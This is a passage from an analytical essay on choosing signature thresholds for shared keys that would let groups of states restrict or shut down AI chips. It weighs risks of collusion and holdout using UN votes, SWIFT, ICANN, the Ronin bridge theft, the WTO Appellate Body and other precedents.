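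The condition is also sufficient. If every group can act unless it is on the misuse list, no group of potential misusers can act by itself. When a coalition on the refusal list refuses, the remaining key-holders can still act. They cannot be on the misuse list, because the two groups together include everyone, which the condition rules out. Smith notes that ordinary secret sharing can implement any access structure, so it can implement this one.

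For a plain count, one list contains every group of up to a members, and the other contains every group of up to b members. A group from the first list and a group from the second can together include everyone whenever a + b is at least n, which gives the basic condition again.

The idea comes from work on joint computation among people who do not trust one another and have no trusted go-between. Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, showed which coalitions of cheaters such a computation can tolerate. If cheaters follow the procedure but pool what they learn, no two tolerated coalitions may together include everyone, and if cheaters may also break the procedure, no three may. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues explain in *MPC vs. SFE* that these conditions generalise the older limits of 2t < n and 3t < n,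 where any t of the n participants may cheat. The test for enforcement keys is a version of the first condition with separate lists of coalitions for misuse and refusal.

The condition with three coalitions prevents two conflicting orders from both being approved. Each order may have to go through while a different coalition refuses to sign, so the two orders may have only the states outside both coalitions as common signers. At least one of those states must be unwilling to sign both orders. Two refusing coalitions and one coalition of double signers must therefore never include all the key-holders between them. Malkhi and Reiter state the equivalent result for signed data, without writing out a proof, for the case in which the same list covers every kind of failure.

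Smith's definitions also suggest a way to check whether any threshold can work. Once designers have listed the coalitions that might misuse the system, they can work out the list's "dual", which contains every coalition whose absence would leave a group that is not on the list. These are the only coalitions whose refusal a safe system could survive. If the designers are worried about refusal by a coalition outside the dual, no choice of threshold or voting weights will help. They have to change the membership or accept either the risk of misuse or the risk that a refusal blocks the system.

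### Five, two and two

Nine states can have a workable rule even when no threshold on the number of states works. Suppose they form one bloc of five and two blocs of two, and that any one bloc might misuse the system or refuse to sign, but no two blocs would misuse it together or refuse together. At most five states would then join in misuse, and at most five would join in refusing, so safety requires a threshold of at least 6 while liveness requires one of at most 4.

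A rule that requires any two of the three blocs to agree works. Any two blocs leave out the third, so the condition on the lists holds. Neither the bloc of five nor either pair can act alone, and if any one bloc refuses, the other two can still act.

Under this rule, the four signatures of the two pairs are enough, but the five signatures of the large bloc are not, because those five count as one opinion. No m-of-9 threshold can produce that result, since any threshold low enough to accept four signatures would also accept five. Two layers of shared keys could implement the rule.

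However, the rule does not prevent conflicting orders. The five and the dishonest pair could sign one order while the dishonest pair and the other pair signed a contradictory one. Only the dishonest pair would have signed both. Malkhi and Reiter give an example in which whole clusters of computers fail together, and treat each cluster as one "super-element". For signed data, their example needs more than three clusters.

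Four blocs would be enough if at most one were dishonest. If the nine states divided into one bloc of three and three blocs of two, the rule could require any three blocs to agree. Any two orders would then share at least two blocs, and at least one of those would be honest. Counting states individually would still fail, because at least seven signatures would be needed for safety if the bloc of three signed two conflicting orders, but only six states would remain if that bloc refused to sign.

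### How much depends on knowing the blocs

Both the formula and the lists assume that the designer knows which states form blocs. The more closely a rule is fitted to a particular set of alliances, the more harm a mistake about those alliances can do. Under the two-of-three rule, if the two pairs were secretly allied, their four signatures would give them control of the system. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, the same four states could block an order but not issue one.

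Writing the map down also has drawbacks. Malkhi and Reiter point out that a system that reveals which failures it can survive also reveals which it cannot, and so helps an attacker choose targets. They describe an alternative that does not require users to know the list of survivable failures, but it needs n to be at least 5f. Such a list would be hard to hide from the parties to a treaty, who would have to agree on it first. Some governments would also object to a treaty that officially described them as another state's followers.

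A second assumption is that each bloc always acts together. This matters less for a rule that counts states than for one that counts blocs. A threshold that can withstand five states acting together can also withstand any three or four of them, so a split within the bloc does no harm. Under the two-of-three rule, the effect of a split depends on how each bloc agrees. If one member can sign for a whole bloc, two bribed governments from different blocs can control the system. If every member has to sign, two governments from different blocs can stop it, because every possible pair of blocs includes at least one of them.

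The lists also give a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. Almost any coalition is conceivable, and a designer who listed them all would never find a workable rule. For example, if the designer lists eight states as a group that might misuse the keys and the ninth as a state that might refuse to use them, no design works, because the two together include every state. The designer therefore has to leave some coalitions off, depending on how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do.

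Finally, the calculation covers one kind of action at a time, and the same group's refusal may do much more harm for one action than for another. If the four chip-supply states refused to decrypt a model's weights, the joint project could not run the model until they changed their minds. A designer could reasonably leave that refusal off the list and choose 6-of-9 to restrain the Five Eyes states. But if the four refused to sign an urgent shutdown, the damage might be permanent, so that refusal would have to stay on the list, and none of the nine possible thresholds would work.

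## Low thresholds and collusion by aligned states or great powers

A coalition with enough keys could misuse an enforcement system by loosening the rules for its own AI projects and racing ahead of everyone else, or by shutting down a rival's chips and data centres. The likelihood of each depends on which governments would sign together. The evidence on that comes mostly from United Nations votes and disputes over other shared systems.

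### Racing ahead

Suppose AI chips enforce a limit on training, and a coalition that wants to exceed it needs m signatures on a looser rule. If every chip must follow the same rule, the change also lets the coalition's rivals exceed the old limit, so the coalition gains much only if it already has the most chips or the best researchers. It gains far more if orders can apply to particular devices, or if it can secretly install the looser rule in its own data centres.

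Some systems might leave training unrestricted until the key-holders order a stop. A coalition that wanted to race could then try to block the order by withholding its signatures. A low threshold would make blocking harder, because fewer other states would need to sign.

Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of when a bloc gains by racing. Two rival blocs have agreed to limit AI. Each values the existing balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at W, and losing it at 0. With probability c, the race ends in a catastrophe for both, which each also values at 0. Otherwise, the bloc that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth W(1 − c)p on average, and neither bloc gains by breaking it if this is below 1.

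For example, Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5, meaning that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and c = 10%. The agreement then holds as long as p is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. If W is 2, p has to stay below 0.56.

The same formula gives a rough value for control of the keys. When each side can drop the rules as soon as it catches the other cheating, the cheater has only a short head start, and with p at 0.5, cheating is worth about 0.68. A coalition that reaches the threshold can unlock its own chips while its rival's stay locked. If that raises p to 0.9, cheating is worth about 1.2, which is more than the agreement is worth.

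However, a bloc's members would have to share the prize. A small ally that expects to remain a junior partner might value victory at only 1.1. Even with p at 1, cheating would be worth 0.99 to it, so the bloc's leader would have to pay or pressure it to sign. With a higher threshold, the leader has to persuade more partners. All these values are guesses, and losing the race has the same value in the model as a catastrophe. If losing is less bad than that, cheating is more tempting than it is in the model.

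Outsiders who discover the cheating could respond with sanctions or force, try to break the restrictions on their own chips, or build new chips without them, but none of these is quick. According to Aarne and Petrie, no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and governments might deliberately spread production so that no bloc could make them alone. That would discourage a bloc from leaving the agreement, but it would also keep a bloc from building unrestricted chips after its rivals had used their keys to exempt themselves.

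### Disabling a rival

A coalition can shut down a rival's machines only if it has m signatures on a stop order and the system accepts orders aimed at particular devices, places or types of chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a location lock that lets a chip work only if it is close enough to an authorised server. They point out that the server's owner could not discriminate between devices. But the owner could still discriminate between countries, which a rival government would fear most.

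If chips need regular permission to keep running, a coalition can sometimes stop a rival's chips with fewer states, by refusing to renew that permission. Under a 5-of-9 rule, five states could either issue a stop order or block renewal. Under a 7-of-9 rule, a stop order would need seven states, but three could block renewal.

A coalition might gain a good deal just by threatening a shutdown, which could make a rival share its technology or give way in an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie see a possible benefit in this kind of leverage. If each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing, a bloc that was falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share. They would not expect the blocs to use this power regularly. But the arrangement depends on both blocs having the power, and under an ordinary m-of-n threshold, only the larger one might have it.

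A government that expected an attack could disconnect its data centres from the network that carries the commands. This would block a stop order, but it wouldn't help if the chips needed renewed permission to keep running, because a disconnected chip can't receive a renewal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow small-scale computing and certain approved uses, which would limit the damage. They expect major states would still reject a system that could keep them out of the most advanced AI research indefinitely.

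Rival states could also collude. Aarne and Petrie consider a chip with two security processors, each built by one of two rival blocs, which locks if the processors disagree. A country outside both blocs could trust the chip only if it trusted the blocs not to collude. Other countries would have to place the same trust in MIRI's council of the United States and China. Its 2-of-2 threshold seems high to the two members but is very low for every other country. If the United States and China agreed to keep advanced AI for themselves, no other country would have a key to withhold in objection.

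### How far states act together

Political scientists often use votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate which states have similar aims. The simplest method is to count how often two states vote alike, but this can mislead. If the Assembly votes more often one year on a subject that isolates the United States, the US rate of agreement with every ally falls, even though no government has changed its position.

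Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, instead estimate an "ideal point" for each state from 1946 to 2012, which is its position on a line representing attitudes to the US-led international order. In such a model, states well to one side of a resolution's dividing point tend to vote yes, those well to the other side tend to vote no, and those near it tend to abstain. Bailey et al. use the content of the resolutions to keep the scale comparable as the agenda changes.

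States with similar ideal points are natural candidates for a bloc, but ideal points don't show why states vote alike. A government that agrees with Washington can have the same ideal point as one that depends on Washington's money. Gallop and Minhas, in *A network approach to measuring state preferences*, also object that ideal-point models neglect indirect patterns in the network of relations between states. One such pattern, relevant to the design of shared keys, might be two governments that have little to do with each other but follow the same patron.

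*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) studied foreign aid to developing countries that held one of the Council's ten rotating seats. Its US data cover 1946 to 2001, with about 5,400 observations, each for one country in one year. The study compared each country's aid during its two-year term with its aid at other times, after allowing for worldwide and regional trends. On average, US aid was 59% higher during the term. Aid from UN agencies was 8% higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

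They then divided the years into three groups by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the years with the fewest mentions, but almost 170% more in the years with the most. A typical developing country could expect an extra $16 million a year from the United States while on the Council, and $45 million in a high-mention year.

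The timing of the aid supports Kuziemko and Werker's view that the United States was buying influence. Aid was at its usual level in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back. If aid had risen because the seat drew attention to a country's poverty, the increase should have lasted longer. A country also could not time its term to coincide with a crisis, because campaigns for a seat begin years ahead.

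The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Kuziemko and Werker measure percentage changes, so they count years without US aid as one dollar, which makes any later aid look like an enormous increase. When they leave those years out, the rise in important years is only about 40%. They also could not test whether the money changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it, and sponsors usually know the result before they call a vote.

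Even so, a key would probably attract higher bids than a rotating seat. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each rotating member less than 0.2% of the voting power in the Council, measured by how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. By the same measure, each of nine equal key-holders has about 11%. The price would also depend on the threshold. A bloc of four would need only one of the five outsiders at 5-of-9, so it could make them compete to offer the lowest price. At 8-of-9, it would need four of the five, and each could hold out for more.

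Besides paying for support, a government can punish states that withhold it. Kuziemko and Werker note that the United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf War. Money may also influence who gets a seat. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win election to the Council. If states elected some of the key-holders, as they would elect ten members of the council in MIRI's earlier treaty, a rich government could start buying influence before anyone held a key.

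Alliances can also split on major questions. On 24 February 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution from Ukraine and its European allies calling for Russia to withdraw from Ukraine, by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The other eight founders in Forethought's joint AGI project all voted in favour, including the four that belong to the Five Eyes alliance with the United States. A designer who had planned for the five Five Eyes members to vote together against the other four founders would have seen the United States vote alone against the other eight.

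The Security Council voted the same day on an American text that called for an end to the war without blaming Russia. Ten members supported it, including the United States, Russia and China. Britain, France and the Council's three other European members abstained. Few designers of a shared-key system would have listed those three great powers as a bloc. The text passed partly because abstentions by Britain and France did not block it, as they would have under a rule requiring both countries' signatures.

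The split did not extend to every subject. In June 2025, the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declare Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations. The 35-member board agreed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. If the votes had been signatures, they would have met a threshold of 18 but fallen five short of the 24 needed for two-thirds. Sanctions on Russia have shown both agreement and division. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) notes that Washington kept most of its existing measures and added the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, but did not always move in parallel with the EU.

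These votes are weak evidence about how governments would use keys. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a state can vote to please an ally with little risk. Signing an order to shut down another country's data centres could start a war. A government might therefore refuse to sign with an ally it has often voted with, and it might also sign secretly with a state it opposes in public.

Contested votes in the UN Security Council are the most relevant voting evidence, but there are so few that Bailey, Lee and Voeten use speeches instead in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*. Sponsors tend to withdraw proposals that would fail, so the voting record omits many of the disagreements that would be most useful to a designer. Even a long record of voting together would not show that two governments would join in something wrongful, since they may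 have agreed because the proposals were good. Voting data can suggest which coalitions to worry about, but it can't show how likely they are to misuse a key.

### Russian banks and Russian internet domains

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments sought to use shared infrastructure against Russia in two cases. One request succeeded and the other failed within the same few days, which makes the cases useful to compare. Neither is a clear example of wrongful use, because many governments regarded such measures as a justified response to aggression.

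Swift is a cooperative that carries messages between banks about payments. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), adopted five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, banned anyone from providing such messaging to seven named Russian banks from 12 March. The ban also covered any organisation in Russia more than half owned by one of these banks. According to Reuters' *EU excludes seven Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022), the seven included VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, but the EU spared banks in the energy business. LeapRate's *EU bans seven Russian banks from SWIFT* reports that the United States and Britain had pushed for the ban, while some European countries resisted because they relied on Russian energy.

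Swift states that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and, as a Belgian company, must comply with EU law. It had already disconnected Iranian banks under a 2012 EU regulation. Swift has users around the world and lists the Bank of Russia and the People's Bank of China among the central banks in its Oversight Forum, but a seat in that forum gave neither bank a veto over EU law. EU foreign policy decisions of this kind need the support of all 27 member states, which are fairly close allies, and no other state has a vote. The unanimity rule protected the members' own interests, as the exception for energy shows, but it did not protect Russia.

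In the same week, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including ".ru", permanently or temporarily. He also asked it to help revoke security certificates for websites using those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Root servers are the machines that answer queries at the top of the internet's naming system. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces the letters.

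ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused on 2 March. ICANN couldn't carry out some of the requests, because other organisations issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers. On the domains, he objected that ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised parties within the country concerned, and that its agreed policies don't let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. Marby warned that acting on one country's request about another's domain would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system.

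The main difference was who could give the operator an order. The EU had legal authority over Swift, its member states agreed, and the target had no vote. Ukraine had no authority over ICANN, and the existing policy left Russia's domains under Russian control. But ICANN is a Californian corporation, so the US government could have tried to give it orders, as the EU did with Swift, which is Belgian. The US chose not to, so ICANN's neutrality depended on American restraint as well as on its own rules.

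A threshold protects states only if the operator of the AI enforcement system cannot act without the signatures. If a company in one country could switch off chips by itself, that country's parliament could order it to do so, however many foreign key-holders there were. A properly built threshold system would be safer than Swift in this respect, because a country's laws can force only its own key-holder to sign.

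The victims' options would be worse, however, because a data centre full of locked chips has no alternative like those open to a bank without Swift. Such a bank can still send messages in other ways, and a year after the ban the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) addressed whether Russian banks that did so would be breaching it.

### How one company came to control five of nine keys

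The theft from the Ronin bridge shows how a threshold can fail even when no key-holder intends harm. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity, and the bridge let players move cryptocurrency between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis chose this threshold because some validators had trouble keeping up with the chain. A higher threshold might have left legitimate withdrawals without enough signatures.

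Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold. The Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game, ran another. In November 2021, heavy demand led Sky Mavis to ask the DAO for help in offering free transactions, and the DAO gave it permission to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that attackers then compromised a Sky Mavis employee, entered the company's systems and gained control of its four validators. They used the old permission to obtain the DAO's signature too. On 23 March 2022, they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, together worth roughly $600 million. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw money. The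 FBI attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean state.

The 5-of-9 threshold was high enough while Sky Mavis could use only four keys. A temporary permission gave it a fifth without changing the formal list of nine validators. After that, a thief needed to break into only one company to reach the threshold.

After the attack, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to 8-of-9 and began adding validators. Any two unavailable validators could then stop withdrawals, the problem the lower threshold was meant to avoid. The validators' lack of independence seems more important than their small number, which the company blamed for the attack. The attack would also have succeeded with 21 validators and a threshold of 11 if Sky Mavis had run nine of them and been able to sign for two others.

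States could create similar connections without meaning to form a bloc. A small government might keep its signing equipment in an ally's secure facility, buy it from the ally's supplier, or let the ally sign for it during an emergency. These arrangements could continue after they were no longer needed. The victim of a shutdown would notice it, but a secret order that freed some chips from the rules could go unnoticed for much longer than six days.

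### What a low threshold protects against

ICANN's policy on national domains suggests a rule for AI under which nobody could shut down a country's data centres without its consent. This rule would guard very well against misuse of the keys, but it would be useless against a government that protected a dangerous project on its own territory. Such a government would refuse to sign a shutdown order and would ask its allies to refuse too. If there were ten key-holders and the government and four allies refused, the other five could not meet any threshold above five. The evidence that allies act together therefore supports a low threshold for shutdowns as much as it supports a high one to prevent misuse.

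A high threshold also makes it easier to block an order through bribery. With an 8-of-10 threshold, a host government that refuses to sign would need to bribe only two others to refuse. With 3-of-10, it would need to bribe seven. Refusals may also be easier to buy than signatures, because a government that refuses can claim that the evidence did not convince it, while one that signs a wrongful order leaves proof of what it did.

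Stopping too much may also be easier to correct than stopping too little. After a false alarm, engineers can usually restart a data centre and continue training from a saved copy of the model. If a dangerous model escapes its developers' control, or someone steals and copies its weights, no later vote can bring it back. Aarne and Petrie mention a version of this argument, in which each approver gets a veto over AI development because the possible harm would affect everyone. They think the veto might be workable if it covered only research chips, while chips running existing AI services followed fixed rules.

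A wrongful shutdown can be hard to undo. It could interrupt a hospital or an air defence system, and in a close race between rivals, losing two months could decide the result. Three allies might repeat short shutdowns until the target fell behind. If restarting needed more signatures than stopping, they might only have to act once. A government that suffered several such shutdowns would probably stop buying chips that others could control.

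The argument for a low threshold is therefore strongest for briefly stopping the training of the most advanced models when the host government may well refuse to act. It is much weaker for shutting down all of a country's AI services. It does not apply to loosening the rules, because mistakenly freeing the chips could allow the irreversible harm that a low threshold for shutdowns is meant to prevent.

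## High thresholds, vetoes and consensus

The higher the threshold, the fewer states it takes to block a shutdown that nearly everyone else wants. With nine key-holders, four refusals block a shutdown at 6-of-9, three at 7-of-9, two at 8-of-9 and one under unanimity. Any pair of close allies can therefore block a shutdown at 8-of-9.

Blocking is also easier than acting. The states that want a shutdown must collect the signatures they need while a shutdown can still help, but a state that opposes it can withhold its signature indefinitely without giving a reason. If a dangerous model could escape within a week, a week's delay is as effective as a permanent refusal.

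### Selling a signature

When an action needs everyone's consent, each party can refuse until the others pay it to agree. Economists call this holding out. For example, a landowner might hold out for payment if he knows that a planned railway has to cross his field.

Suppose five states hold keys, and shutting down a dangerous project is worth 10 to each of states A, B, C and D but only 1 to state E, which feels less threatened. Under a 5-of-5 threshold, E can refuse to sign unless the others pay it. The other four gain 40 between them, so any price below 40 leaves them better off than no shutdown. If the two sides split the total gain of 41 equally, the four pay E 19.5. E ends up with 20.5, while each of the others keeps about 5. E's threat is believable because a week's delay harms it very little and harms the others a great deal.

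If D sees what E can charge and also demands 19.5, A, B and C would have to pay 39 for a shutdown that is worth only 30 to them. Unless D or E lowers its demand, the shutdown fails, even though all five states would have gained from it.

Under a 4-of-5 threshold, E alone cannot extract concessions for its signature, because the other four can act without it. If D and E both hold out, A, B and C need only one of them and can choose whichever asks for less. This works only while D and E compete. If they form a bloc and refuse to sign separately, they have the same power together that E had alone under unanimity.

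The other states cannot always buy a refusing state's signature. If E runs the dangerous project itself and expects to gain 100 from it, the others cannot afford to pay E enough to sign. They may not know this while they bargain, because a government that wants money and one that wants to protect its project can both claim that the evidence is weak.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, is the UN's permanent forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. It takes every decision by consensus, including procedural ones such as its yearly programme of work, so its threshold is in effect 65-of-65. It has not produced a treaty since it negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1996. In a decision on its work for 2022, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Conference recognised a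 "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations. Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained of "paralysis and deadlock". The Conference did adopt an eight-item agenda for 2026, but an agenda only lists its business and does not commit any state to negotiate.

Much of the deadlock seems to come from blocs withholding consent to win concessions. Western states have wanted to start with a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons. An eastern group has given priority to preventing an arms race in space, and a large group of non-aligned states to nuclear disarmament. No group will let another's subject go ahead without equal treatment for its own, and together these demands are more than the others will accept. Other opposition does not seem open to bargaining. Pakistan has consistently opposed the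 ban on producing nuclear material, which it regards as contrary to its security.

Governments negotiate the programme of work behind closed doors, so a state can block it without the public finding out. Threshold signatures could also hide refusals, because a completed signature does not show which states contributed to it and a failed attempt produces no signature. Designers who want to hold governments accountable for refusing would have to add a public record of each request and reply.

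When Pakistan's ambassador Tahir Hussain Andrabi took over the Conference's presidency in August 2026, he defended it by pointing out that it had negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). He compared the Conference to a bus, which is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination.

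He is right that consensus does not always produce deadlock, since the Conference agreed on a ban on chemical weapons in the early 1990s. The test ban is weaker evidence for his view, because India refused to accept the final text and the treaty's supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote. The treaty also has a very high threshold for taking effect, since all 44 named states must ratify it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not done so.

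Supporters of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons avoided the Conference by negotiating through the General Assembly. States could not get around a blocked decision in a shared-key system this way, because another assembly could not produce a signature that the chips would accept.

### Investigators whose mandates expire

Two UN Security Council investigations ended because Russia, one of five permanent members with a veto, prevented the renewal of their mandates. Each mandate had an end date, so the investigations ended without the Council voting to close them.

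The Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to establish who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia initially supported it, but rejected its findings after the investigators placed some of the blame on the Syrian government, Russia's ally, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. In October 2017, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend the mandate for a year, but Russia vetoed the extension, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. Russia vetoed another extension on 16 November, the tenth time it had blocked Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

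The Joint Mechanism's mandate was due to end at midnight the next day, and Japan proposed extending it by 30 days to give Security Council members time to discuss changes. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records 12 votes in favour, two against and one abstention. The proposal failed because one of the votes against came from Russia, which has a veto. Russia's ambassador said that any extension was possible only if "fundamental flaws" were fixed first.

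The second investigation concerned sanctions on North Korea. A panel of eight experts had reported on violations since 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. In March 2024 the members postponed the next renewal vote to allow more negotiation, but Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) notes that the talks did not seem to have produced a revised text. On 28 March, 13 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal.

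The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia's representative called the panel biased and a weapon of the West. The American representative gave a different explanation, that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. The record also illustrates what a hold-out can demand. Malta's representative said that the sponsors had already made the panel's midterm report confidential and linked the renewal to wider discussions about the sanctions. South Korea's representative said that Russia wanted a one-year limit on the entire sanctions regime.

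Accepting a one-year limit would have been a major concession. The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them required a Council decision, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. With the limit, Russia could have ended all the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal. The other members refused and lost the panel, but the sanctions stayed in force, as the Associated Press (2024) pointed out. Russia's veto could end the monitoring but not the sanctions because only the monitoring needed renewal.

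A renewal requirement also lets a state decide again when it knows much more about whom the rules will hurt. In 2015 Russia could not be sure whom the investigators in Syria would blame, but by 2017 it knew. If an AI inspection body needed unanimous renewal every year, any key-holder that the inspectors had caught cheating could block it. Regular renewal is useful because it lets members end a body that has become biased or useless, but under a veto rule one state can make that judgement even when 12 or 13 of the other 14 disagree.

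After the veto ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea, eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work. The team's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025) lists the members as the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

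WorldECR's *New North Korea sanctions monitoring team faces ‘legitimacy’ challenges* (2025) summarises an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which found serious obstacles to the replacement team's effectiveness and legitimacy. The Daily Maverick reported that North Korea called the team "recklessly formed". The team excludes Russia and China but includes all nine founders that Forethought proposes for a joint AGI project, so the states best able to organise a replacement are also the ones that outsiders are most likely to see as a bloc.

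Monitoring is fairly easy to replace, because any group of governments can gather and publish information. But if a veto blocked a shutdown order, the other key-holders could not form a new group and sign the order themselves. They would have to use sanctions or force, or persuade the owner to turn the machines off.

### An appeals court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes between its 166 members. A panel hears each case first, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. The WTO needs consensus to begin choosing new Appellate Body members, according to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body* by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

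The United States refused to fill vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, which shrank as its members' terms ended. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving only one member, so no new appeal could go ahead, as *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) describes. The last member had gone by December 2020. To block appeals, the United States only had to keep refusing, without overturning a ruling, leaving the WTO or persuading anyone to join it. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start the appointments, and the United States again declined, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It was the 102nd time the group had made the proposal.

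One state's refusal has also given every other member a way to escape a ruling. A government that loses a case can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, which leaves the ruling pending. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director counted 25 of these "appeals into the void". Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States itself made such an appeal in February 2026, against a ruling on American tax credits. That same month, it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time.

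The damage is serious but partial. Many governments choose not to appeal so that rulings can take effect. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) says that members have brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began. It also says that the WTO's director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions.

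According to Pelc, 16 members also created a substitute in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals. Barbados became its 60th member in 2026, as Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* reported. But the arrangement covers only disputes between its participants. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists China, the European Union and Japan as participants, but not the United States.

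The United States has a substantive complaint that the Appellate Body invented obligations governments had never accepted, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative says in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that limits on the judges protect the country from rules that Congress has not approved. Even if that complaint is correct, the veto is a crude remedy because it also took away appeals in disputes between other governments, including disputes in which the United States had no interest.

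Using the refusal to bargain for reform has not produced a settlement in almost seven years. By April 2026 the United States was asking whether a reformed system was possible at all. The refusal does it little harm as long as it can appeal unfavourable rulings to a body that cannot hear them, so its position is much like state E's.

An AI enforcement body could fail in the same way if its inspectors or technical director served fixed terms and each replacement needed every key-holder's consent. A state could then stop inspections, without obstructing any of them, by objecting to each new candidate until the existing inspectors' terms ended.

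### Lost keys and withheld keys

A high threshold can also cause failure even when nobody refuses to take part. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic society, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to change the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key and could not recover it, so nobody could count the votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association as calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

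The association cancelled the election and decided to rerun it with a 2-of-3 threshold. Turner reported that it also promised clearer written procedures for the trustees, and that Yung resigned. The new threshold removed the protection that had justified the old one, because any two trustees could now collude. Readers of Schneier's post noticed this, and one recommended 3-of-5 instead, which would guard against both a lost key and collusion between two trustees but require two more trustees.

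Accidents like this one call for a different remedy from deliberate refusals. Suppose that each of nine governments has a 5% chance of being unable to sign when a shutdown order arrives, perhaps because of a lost key or a missing official. If these accidents are independent, the chance that they block the order is as follows:

| Threshold | Absences that block the order | Chance of at least that many |
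|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.003% |
| 6-of-9 | 4 | 0.06% |
| 7-of-9 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 8-of-9 | 2 | 7% |
| 9-of-9 | 1 | 37% |

Moving from 9-of-9 to 7-of-9 almost removes the risk of accidental failure, but it gives no protection against three states that deliberately refuse as a bloc. The risk of deliberate refusal depends much more on the size of the likely bloc than on the reliability of each government.

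States can also prevent or repair most losses. They can keep backups, rehearse the signing procedure and prove regularly that they still have their shares, as IANA requires of the people who hold the recovery shares for the internet's root key. If the threshold is below unanimity, the remaining key-holders can create a new share for a state that has lost its own. If every share is required, they cannot, because the remaining shares do not contain enough information to recreate the lost one. In the chip design by Aarne and Petrie, one approver's lost key would prevent any new rules unless the chips had a way to accept a replacement.

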